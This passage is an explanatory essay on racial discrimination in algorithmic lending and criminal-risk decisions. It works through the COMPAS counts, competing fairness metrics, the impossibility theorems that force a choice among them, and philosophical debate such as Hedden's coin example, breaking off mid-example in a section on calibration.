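# Racial Discrimination in Algorithmic Decisions and the Limits of Fairness Metrics

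## Decision algorithms and the meanings of racial discrimination

An algorithmic decision system is a statistical or machine-learning model together with the rule and the people that turn its output into a decision about someone. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan and at what price, employers use them to screen job applicants, and many US courts consult them before deciding who waits for trial in jail. Many of these systems do not use race as an input, but their decisions can still affect people of different races very differently. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and campaigners disagree about when that counts as racial discrimination. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using the word "discrimination" for several different complaints.

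When Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, loan applicants typically met with an officer, and the worry was how that officer might use such wide discretion. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett et al., 2025) describes how online lenders have since handed much of the officer's work to models that exclude race. Lenders are now also building language models into mortgage lending, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson et al., 2026).

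### One loan application, step by step

Suppose that Alicia, a 29-year-old Black nurse, applies online for a three-year personal loan of $10,000. Her application goes through the usual steps for such a loan.

The process starts well before she applies, with the lender's records of past loans. Race can affect these records even if nobody wrote it down. A lender sees repayment only from people to whom it lent, so if earlier loan officers turned away reliable Black applicants, the records don't show that those people would have repaid. Past refusals also leave people with less credit history for later lenders to consider. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), an economic study that linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to mortgage records, points out that unequal access to credit leads to unequal information in later credit reports.

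Next, the lender picks a target, the recorded outcome that the model should predict. No database records who is a "good borrower," so the lender has to substitute an event that can be counted. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) observes of employers that reasonable people will define "good" in different ways, and that each definition can weigh more or less heavily on a protected group. If an employer uses managers' ratings as the target and the managers underrate Black staff, the model will reproduce the underrating. Alicia's lender chooses default, meaning failure to repay.

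The features are the facts about each applicant that go into the model, such as income, debts, length of credit history, and perhaps a postcode or a university. Alicia's race is not among them, since US law bars lenders from collecting it for loans other than mortgages. But some features, called proxies, carry information about race. A postcode is a proxy in a segregated city. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, describes another case. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate of the institution they had attended. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million. A school's average default rate reflects how an applicant's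 classmates repaid their loans, so a careful borrower from a school with many defaults scores no better on that feature than her classmates who defaulted.

In training, a computer adjusts the weight on each feature until the model's predictions fit the past loans as closely as possible. The fit tends to be best for the kinds of borrowers who are common in the records. Training can also copy old judgments. The state alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate the decisions of its earlier process, including those left to staff discretion.

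The model gives Alicia a risk score of 0.12, an estimated 12% chance of default. If the score is accurate, about 12 of every 100 applicants who receive it will default. A score can be accurate on average across all borrowers but too high or too low for one group. Coots and colleagues audited about 80,000 loans from a US online platform whose model ignored race. Loans to Black borrowers earned the lender 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. When the researchers built their own race-blind model from the platform's features, it underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default, which would explain why those borrowers got relatively cheap loans. The researchers had to reconstruct the model because the platform withheld its actual score, and they relied on estimates of each borrower's race. They tested only prices, so a lender that unfairly refused Black applicants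 could still pass.

The lender then sets a threshold, the score above which it treats a person differently. Alicia's lender refuses anyone above 10%. That number depends on how the lender weighs a bad loan against a lost customer, and facts about borrowers alone don't determine it. Any single threshold will exclude more of whichever group has more people with high scores. Some lenders also apply rules that bypass the score. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically declined applicants who did not have at least a green card, before considering their ability to repay.

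The result is a decision to refuse the loan or approve it at a stated rate. On the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, software alone made this decision. At other lenders, an employee may overrule the model, and race can again influence the outcome. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice change both approvals and prices, with no written policy on when to do so. An underwriter might, for example, offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. An underwriter might also decide in Alicia's favor, knowing something about nurses' job security that isn't in the model. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of systems that flag a model's doubtful predictions for human review, identifies as most troubling a hypothetical case in which the model rates an applicant low risk and the lender refuses anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic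 Fairness* reports some field evidence from the courts, where Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to impose cash bail against a risk tool's recommendation when the defendant was Black.

### Base rates and fairness metrics

Suppose that 12% of Black borrowers and 8% of white borrowers in the lender's records defaulted. These percentages are base rates, the share of each group for whom the target (here, default) occurs. They do not show why the groups' default rates differ, and they would change if the lender had chosen another target or had lent to other people.

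A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's outputs, or their relation to outcomes, between groups. The simplest one in lending divides one group's approval rate by another's. If the lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Coots and colleagues call this the most common way to assess lending algorithms. It is easy to use because an auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's race. But prejudice, a proxy, a faulty score and a real difference in ability to repay can all produce a ratio of 0.75.

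Other metrics use outcomes, such as the share of people who would have repaid but were marked as high risk by the model. Lenders mostly lack the information for these metrics, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson partly addressed this by checking whether people whose mortgage applications had failed later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

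### Four complaints

Alicia believes that race had something to do with her refusal. She might mean any of four things.

Alicia might mean that the lender treated her worse because of her race, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. For example, an underwriter might forgive a white applicant's missed payment but refuse Alicia, whose record is the same, because she is Black. A lender that deliberately used postcodes to keep Black borrowers out would be doing the same thing through a proxy. Barocas and Selbst doubted that this would be common, at least in hiring, where discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little by disguising it.

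She might instead object to a neutral rule with unequal effects. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes a lender that marks down applicants from schools with high default rates, which penalises Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. US law calls this disparate impact if the rule lacks adequate justification. An unequal effect can therefore support a claim but does not prove it, because the lender may be able to justify the rule. In lending, according to Coots and colleagues, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported in April on a rule under which the federal consumer-finance regulator stopped applying the doctrine to credit, though the law firm Greenberg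 Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the rule.

Another complaint is that an algorithm is less accurate for one group, as when a credit score predicts repayment less reliably for Black applicants than for white applicants. Blattner and Nelson found a gap of this kind in a widely used US score. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. It was about 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. The sparseness and make-up of people's credit files accounted for roughly half of the gap. Unlike the online platform's loan estimates, which were off in one direction for a whole group, a noisy score errs in both directions.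 It hurts borrowers who would repay but cannot show it. In Blattner and Nelson's economic model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half.

Finally, Alicia might say that the system deepens existing racial inequality. For example, a lender might correctly predict that people whose families were kept poor by past discrimination will default more often, refuse them loans, and so help to keep them poor, even if nobody meant any harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that a decision maker has a moral reason not to carry an earlier injustice forward, although other reasons can outweigh it. Structural racism is a wider term for racial disadvantage that laws, institutions and norms together maintain, whether or not anyone intends it. The textbook chapter *Relative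 notions of fairness* uses left-handed people to explain why scale matters. A single employer who rejects them is being arbitrary, but if handedness also decided who got credit, housing and schooling, it would determine people's standing in society, as race has done.

A lender that corrects one kind of discrimination can commit another. Coots and colleagues found that adding race to their model corrected its estimates for Black borrowers, but using race to set loan terms is disparate treatment under US law. The correction would also have cut Black applicants' approval rate by about three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, a bad outcome if the goal is to reduce racial inequality in access to credit. Barocas and Selbst similarly distinguished models that discriminate because they are "not good enough" from models that discriminate because they are "too good".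 Better data would help with the first kind, but it would not stop a model from reproducing inequality that it measures accurately.

### Treated worse than others, or worse than anyone should be

As stated so far, all four complaints compare one group with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that some complaints about algorithms do not, and it borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. He wrote in 1974 that what a person is due sometimes depends on how others fare and sometimes does not. A comparative complaint is that a person fared worse than others did, while a non-comparative complaint is that she fared worse than she should have, however others fared. The US constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process roughly parallel these two kinds of complaint. Some writers would reserve the word "fairness" for comparative cases and call the rest "justice",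 but the choice of label matters little.

The letter refusing Alicia might give a false reason. Massachusetts alleged that something similar happened at Earnest, where staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu and picked a different one if the true reason was missing. If a lender misinformed every applicant like this, no group could complain of being treated worse than another, but each applicant would still have been wronged. The encyclopedia's other possible wrongs of this kind include basing a decision on inaccurate predictions, judging an individual by generalisations about her group, using a process that nobody can explain to her, and not having a human decide when she was owed a human decision maker. Philosophers dispute several of these, partly because human judgment is often inaccurate and opaque too.

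A complaint about accuracy can be of either kind. Alicia may object that the score is less accurate for Black applicants than for white ones, or that it is too inaccurate for anyone to base a loan on it. These complaints call for different remedies. A lender could close the gap between groups by making its scores less accurate for white applicants, which would answer the comparative complaint but leave Alicia's score as unreliable as before. Abeba Birhane notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that methods for equalising fairness measures often work by making some or all groups worse off. Because a fairness metric compares groups, it cannot detect a wrong that a system does to everyone equally.

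### How metrics came to the centre

Researchers had written about bias in computer systems for decades before 2016, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry traces the present literature to a dispute that year. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By another measure the tool treated the groups alike, because defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Computer scientists then proved that no tool can satisfy both measures except in unusual circumstances. The proofs gave the field a precise problem, and researchers proposed more measures. In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden listed eleven. Many came to assume that fairness must be a formula and that the only question was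 which one. Others never accepted this. Ben Green and Lily Hu argued in 2018 that treating a conflict between statistics as proof that fairness is impossible was "mistaking the map for the territory", and Birhane describes critics who argue that metrics leave out power and structural injustice altogether. If an auditor reports that Alicia's lender has passed or failed one of these measures, what does that show about any of her four possible complaints?

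## Measures of group fairness, and why they conflict

An auditor can compute all the common fairness metrics from each person's race, what the system predicted for them, and what happened afterwards. A lender like Alicia's seldom knows whether the people it turned away would have repaid. ProPublica had all three facts for thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida.

Most people booked into jail in Broward County answered a questionnaire, and COMPAS turned their answers into a risk score from 1 to 10. Northpointe (now equivant), which sold the program, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later court records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffending if police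 arrested them for a new crime within two years, though arrests are an imperfect record of who committed a crime. Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones, so the reporters grouped the two as "higher risk" and flagged any defendant who scored 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, did not reoffend (true negatives, TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
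| Flagged, did not reoffend (false positives, FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended (false negatives, FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged, reoffended (true positives, TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Everyone | 3,696 | 2,454 |

### The measures, worked on the Broward counts

Each measure divides some of these cells by others. Most of the confusion about them comes from the denominators.

| Measure | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
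|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 2,174 / 3,696 = 58.8% | 854 / 2,454 = 34.8% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

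Statistical parity requires the same share of each group to be flagged. COMPAS violates it, with flag rates that differ by 24 percentage points. A perfect predictor would also violate it, because it would flag exactly the 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants who reoffended. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They add that a lender can satisfy parity by approving the same percentage of each group, even if it chooses qualified applicants in one and unqualified applicants in the other.

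The false positive rate is the percentage of people who did not reoffend who were flagged as higher risk. It is easily confused with the percentage of flagged people who did not reoffend. ProPublica confused the two in one sentence of a reply to its critics, which described 45% of higher-risk Black defendants as misclassified, against 23% of white ones. Those figures are false positive rates. Among flagged defendants, 37.0% of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 40.9% of white defendants (349 of 854) did not reoffend, so the racial gap is in the opposite direction.

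Equalized odds requires both error rates to match. In the general definition that Hardt and colleagues give, the prediction must be independent of group membership once one knows the outcome. For yes-or-no predictions this comes to two equations:

Pr(flagged | did not reoffend, Black) = Pr(flagged | did not reoffend, white)

Pr(flagged | reoffended, Black) = Pr(flagged | reoffended, white)

They also propose a looser condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the good outcome. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In Broward County, the good outcome is staying free of arrest, so equal opportunity would require equal false positive rates but not equal false negative rates.

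Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties under a simple sentencing rule. If defendants flagged as high risk receive a fixed extra penalty, the racial gap in average penalty among people who do not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. So if the penalty were 100 extra days in jail, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 21 more days on average than white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 20 more days.

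Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. Chouldechova calls equal values across groups predictive parity. COMPAS comes close, at 63.0% for Black defendants and 59.1% for white defendants. The gap is wider among defendants it did not flag, of whom 35.0% of Black defendants and 28.8% of white defendants reoffended.

Calibration within groups asks the same kind of question at every score instead of on either side of a cut-off. The definition in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, is strict: of the people in each group whose score is 0.3, 30% must have the outcome. Chouldechova's is weaker and asks only that people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups:

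Pr(reoffended | score = s, Black) = Pr(reoffended | score = s, white), for every s

Only the weaker version applies directly to COMPAS, because a score of 7 out of 10 is a rank, not a 70% chance of reoffending. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, give the reoffending rates for a slightly smaller sample of the same defendants. Among low scorers, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants reoffended. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scorers, and 73% and 75% for high scorers. The rates are fairly close, though the Black rate is higher in every category.

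A calibrated score can still have different positive predictive values for different racial groups. Suppose that 55% of medium scorers and 75% of high scorers reoffend, whatever their race. If one group's flagged members are half medium and half high scorers, its positive predictive value is 65%. If another group's are four-fifths medium and one-fifth high, its value is 59%. The values differ only because the mix of medium and high scorers differs between the groups.

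These measures use only race, prediction and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call them "oblivious" because they ignore what the features are and how the model combines them. The researchers prove that two situations can produce exactly the same joint statistics even though race is connected to the features and the outcome in different ways. No oblivious measure can distinguish two such situations, even when most people would judge one fairer than the other. Alicia's first complaint, that the lender treated her worse because of her race, is about that connection, so an error-rate table can give her a reason to look further but can't settle the complaint.

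### The quarrel over COMPAS

Northpointe answered ProPublica's charge of racial bias by arguing that the reporters had chosen the wrong statistics. The objection, as summarised in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, was that the reporters' classification statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates. Northpointe pointed instead to the groups' similar predictive values, and described the unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores.

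The reporters stood by their conclusion. One of their weaker counterarguments was that COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants when only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. This is true, but it adds little to the error counts, because the number flagged minus the number who reoffended always equals the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives (805 − 532 = 273 for Black defendants and 349 − 461 = −112 for white defendants).

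ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also relied on likelihood ratios, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica took this to mean that a flagged white defendant is more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant. But by ProPublica's own counts, 59.1% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63.0% of flagged Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag changes the odds of reoffending, and those odds were higher for Black defendants before any flag. The ratios do show that the flag was more informative about white defendants, which is a fair but different criticism.

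Northpointe also complained that the reporters had set the cut-off too low by counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica replied that a higher cut-off made the disparity look worse. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as flags, the false positive rate is 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

ProPublica's regression is harder to dismiss because it adjusted for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. After these adjustments, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Chouldechova ran a similar analysis on people who did not reoffend. The odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants before adjustment, and about 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, priors and charge. So longer criminal records do not account for the whole gap in false positives. But this does not show that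 COMPAS overstated Black defendants' risk. Its questionnaire has more than 130 questions (Barenstein, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019), and answers left out of these regressions may also predict arrest.

Barenstein's main finding was a mistake in ProPublica's widely used data. To follow people for two years, ProPublica needed to drop everyone scored after April 1, 2014, but it dropped only those who had not reoffended and kept the 998 who had. Removing those 998 people lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants.

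The mistake barely affected ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rates cannot change, because their denominators contain only people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates barely move (to 27.9% for Black defendants and 48.8% for white ones), because the 998 extra people had scores similar to those of other reoffenders. The correction has a larger effect on positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe preferred. It drops from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white ones, so the gap grows from about four points to six. According to Barenstein, neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the error.

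### Why different base rates force a choice

Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right about their own measure. Chouldechova showed why a tool like COMPAS could hardly have satisfied them both.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The reoffenders number pN, and the tool flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so TP = pN(1 − FNR). The others number (1 − p)N, and the tool flags a fraction FPR of those, so FP = (1 − p)N × FPR. Now look only at the flagged people. Since PPV is the share of them who reoffend, FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Substituting the first two expressions into the third and solving for FPR gives

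FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any yes-or-no prediction because it only restates how the four cells relate. For Black defendants in Broward County, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is 0.448, the rate in the table.

Suppose a developer adjusted COMPAS so that both groups had a positive predictive value of 0.60 and a false negative rate of 0.35. For a group with a base rate of 51.4%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.058 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 46%. For a group with a base rate of 39.4%, it gives 0.650 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 28%. This result doesn't depend on the model's features or the developer's motives. When the other two measures are equal across groups, the ratio of the false positive rates equals the ratio of the groups' odds of reoffending, which is about 1.6 here. Using Barenstein's corrected base rates raises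 the ratio to about 1.7, which makes the conflict slightly sharper.

Chouldechova describes three options for a developer, each of which gives up one equality. The first keeps predictive values equal and lowers the Black false positive rate to the white level, but it would miss around 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% now. The second also keeps predictive values equal, but equalises false negative rates and lets false positive rates differ. The third equalises both error rates and accepts unequal predictive values, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thinks the third may be best in some cases, because the first two reduce the gap in penalties for one set of people while possibly widening it for another.

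Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They consider calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions: people who have the outcome should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

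Suppose that in both groups, reoffenders have an average score of x and everyone else has an average score of y. A group with base rate p then has an overall average of px + (1 − p)y, which must equal p if its scores are calibrated. With x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, this holds only when p = 0.5, so two groups with different base rates can't both have calibrated scores. Both can be calibrated only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

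When base rates are equal, some score always meets all three conditions, but the one guaranteed to do so gives everyone the same number, which doesn't help a judge choose between defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The theorem isn't specific to software, so a parole board that wrote down its own probability estimates would face the same limits.

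### An accounting identity

The theorems show that at least one fairness measure must be violated, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) quantify the violation in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, assuming only that the score is globally calibrated. This means, for example, that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome when all groups are combined.

They then define two quantities for a pair of groups, A and B. Miscalibration is the difference between A's and B's outcome rates among people with the same score. Imbalance is the difference between A's and B's average scores among people with the same outcome. Each is a weighted sum over scores or outcomes, in which the weight is the share of the population at that point times A's share of those people times B's share. Places where one group is nearly absent therefore count for little. For a yes-or-no outcome,

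miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the actual outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

Suppose groups A and B have 5,600 people each, and 3,360 people in A (60%) and 2,240 in B (40%) reoffend. A then makes up 60% of the reoffenders and 40% of the non-reoffenders, so the bracket equals 0.2. We can compare three ways of scoring these people. The first gives everyone 0.5. The second gives each person their group's base rate, 0.6 or 0.4. The third uses informative features and gives 0.9 to 3,500 people in A and 2,100 in B, and 0.1 to everyone else. These scores are accurate in both groups.

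| Score | Mean squared error | Total | Miscalibration | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Group base rate | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Informative score | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 |

The first score is perfectly balanced because everyone gets 0.5, but members of A reoffend 20 percentage points more often than members of B. That gap, multiplied by its weight of 0.25, accounts for the entire total of 0.050. The second score removes the miscalibration but introduces imbalance, since members of A now score 0.2 higher than members of B whether or not they reoffend. The third score reduces both the error and the total by well over half.

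Accuracy and fairness are complements in this sense. Group sizes and base rates fix the bracket, so a developer who keeps the score globally calibrated can reduce the total violation only by predicting better. An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged only shifts unfairness from one kind of violation to the other, and one that makes predictions worse increases the total. When Elzayn and Goldin ran standard fairness toolkits on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another and raise the total.

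The complementarity holds for the sum but not for each part. From the first row to the second, the score becomes slightly more accurate while imbalance rises from 0 to 0.048, which anyone who cares mainly about error rates would consider worse. The complementarity also depends on a yes-or-no outcome. For a continuous outcome, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect prediction that is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' averages differ.

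"Total unfairness" is also a slightly misleading name, because it measures how far the criteria are from all being met at once, not the harm done to either group. In the Broward counts, if each flagged person is assigned the overall reoffending rate for flagged people and each unflagged person the rate for unflagged people, the total is 0.0263, made up of 0.0116 of miscalibration and 0.0147 of imbalance. The imbalance means that Black defendants were scored more harshly than white defendants who behaved the same way. The miscalibration means that Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label, so the label, if anything, favored them, and a Black defendant would object only to the imbalance.

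### Equal error rates from calibrated scores

Each theorem applies both demands to a single output, either the score or the flag. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it, using one cut-off for everybody, to have equal error rates. Meeting both requirements is often possible, even when base rates differ.

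Groups A and B show how this can happen. With the informative score and a cut-off of 0.5, the false positive rate is 15.6% in A and 6.3% in B, while the false negative rate is 6.3% in A and 15.6% in B. Suppose 300 of A's 3,500 high scorers are chosen at random and moved to A's low-scoring set. Of the 3,200 who remain, 90% still reoffend, but the rate in the enlarged low-scoring set rises to 20%, so everyone in it now scores 0.2. In B, 300 randomly chosen low scorers are moved to the high-scoring set. That set now has 2,400 people, 80% of whom reoffend, so they all score 0.8, and the rest of B stay at 0.1. Every score is still accurate within its group and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but all four error rates are now 14.3%.

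A decision maker will accept this only if, in each group, the outcome rate is at least as high as the cut-off among flagged people and below it among the others. A judge who acted only on risks above 85% would not flag anyone in B on the new scores. Better features make a solution easier to find, because they leave more room to blur the scores before these conditions fail. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the Broward data with a cut-off of 0.54, and it removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

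The theorems still hold. Predictive values are still unequal, as Chouldechova's identity requires, with flags correct 90% of the time in A and 80% in B. The scores also still violate Kleinberg's balance conditions, and by more than before. Reoffenders' scores now average 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B, a gap of 0.1, up from 0.075. The gap grew because blurring the scores raised their mean squared error from 0.09 to 0.12, which raised the total in the accounting identity from 0.018 to 0.024. Since the scores are calibrated, the whole total is imbalance.

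The procedure also has to know each person's race, because it blurs the two groups' scores differently, and it decides some people's treatment at random. In the example, it raises wrong decisions from 1,120 to 1,600. Most of the equalising comes from treating people worse, as 30 fewer people in A are wrongly flagged but 270 more in B are.

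## Whether fairness requires any of these measures

Since a developer usually has to give up at least one popular metric, it matters what the metrics are for. A metric might define fairness, or at least state a condition that every fair system must meet. It might instead be a design constraint that developers should meet even if missing it is not unfair in itself. Or it might be a warning sign that gives an auditor a reason to look for unfairness elsewhere. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first role, and a metric that fails in that role can still be useful as a design constraint or a warning sign.

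### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the best-known case against defining fairness by metrics. He imagines a population in which each person randomly receives a coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coins will land heads, Hedden's predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score, so someone with a coin labeled 0.75 gets a score of 0.75. It predicts heads for every score above 0.5.

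Hedden's first premise is that this predictor is perfectly fair to people in both rooms. It ignores which room a person is in, the label is clearly the right thing to look at, and the label is not a proxy for the room. He adds that no other method could be expected to predict as well. His second premise is that the predictor can still violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria he collected, all except calibration within groups. His third is that fairness does not require any criterion that a perfectly fair predictor can violate. It follows that fairness requires none of the ten.

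In Hedden's example, room A holds 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Heads come up for 9 + 1 people in room A and 6 + 4 in room B, so the base rate is 10 out of 20 in both.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
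| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Negative predictive value | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
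| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

The rooms differ because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while every coin in room B has a chance of heads close to 0.5. The base rates are equal, so they can't be the cause. Even Elzayn and Goldin's "total unfairness" would be zero here, since room A's higher average score among people whose coins land heads cancels its lower average among people whose coins land tails.

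### Whether people are like coins

The arithmetic is correct, so critics have mostly disputed the first premise or how Hedden uses it. One objection is that a prediction about a coin isn't unfair because it has no consequences for anyone. Hedden replies that attaching prizes and penalties to the predictions wouldn't make them unfair to either room. He also doubts that harmless predictions are always fair. In 1995 a woman at a Washington club handed the Black historian John Hope Franklin her coat check, mistaking him for staff at a dinner he was hosting. Some philosophers would say that her belief itself wronged him, regardless of how she acted on it.

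Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, agree that nobody is wronged in the original case but think the verdict depends on what Hedden left out. The game starts to look less fair to them if it is repeated under the same conditions with benefits and burdens attached, and they expect background injustice to make it look worse still. They object to the method because a thought experiment can remove the features that cause an injustice, and a verdict reached without those features may not hold once they are restored.

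Hedden concedes that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and the room has no influence on the coin. He therefore offers a more realistic version, in which a model gives each person their true probability of reoffending, based on features that some of them may have acquired through injustice, and these people are then assigned to rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody is treated unfairly for being in room B. This is right, but because the rooms are still random, the example does not settle cases where the groups with different error rates also differ in the injustice they have suffered, as may happen with race. One counterexample is enough to show that fairness does not require equal error rates between every pair of groups. It does not refute a narrower requirement that applies only to groups a society has wronged.

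In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises another reply, written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Tossing a coin a thousand times reveals its bias without data from any other coin, but a lender cannot watch Alicia take out the same loan a thousand times, so it has to predict her behaviour from other people's. The four do not dispute Hedden's logic, but argue that it covers predictions from a person's own data and that machine learning almost never works that way. Their argument also weakens Hedden's lifelike version, which stipulates that every score equals that individual's probability, because a trained model can at best supply an average for people with similar features. They show that some of the rejected criteria could still be necessary for ordinary machine learning, but not that any of them is.

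The philosopher David Gray Grant defends equalized odds by changing what counts as an error. In his revised version, an error depends on whether the person qualified for favourable treatment at the time of the decision, regardless of later luck. Someone whose coin has a 0.6 chance of heads is a "heads person" even if it lands tails. Hedden's predictor then classifies everyone correctly, so both error rates are zero in both rooms. Equalized odds remains a possible definition of fairness under this revision, but it is harder to apply, because an auditor can count how many released defendants were arrested but can't observe how likely each of them was, on the day of the hearing, to be arrested later.

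### Calibration and the many groups a person belongs to

Hedden's coin example does not count against calibration within groups, and he cautiously defends that measure. If a score of 0.3 went with a 30% risk for white defendants and a 40% risk for Black defendants, a judge would need to know a defendant's race to know what risk the score implied. He thinks using such scores seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He does not think calibration is sufficient for fairness, and he accepts that it can conflict with ignoring group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A had a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B had one with a 0.3 chance, only a predictor that used the room could be calibrated within each room. In that case Hedden would be inclined to let the predictor use group membership.

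Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. In Hu's example, eight equally large groups of people all have a score of 8 out of 10. The outcome occurs at these rates:

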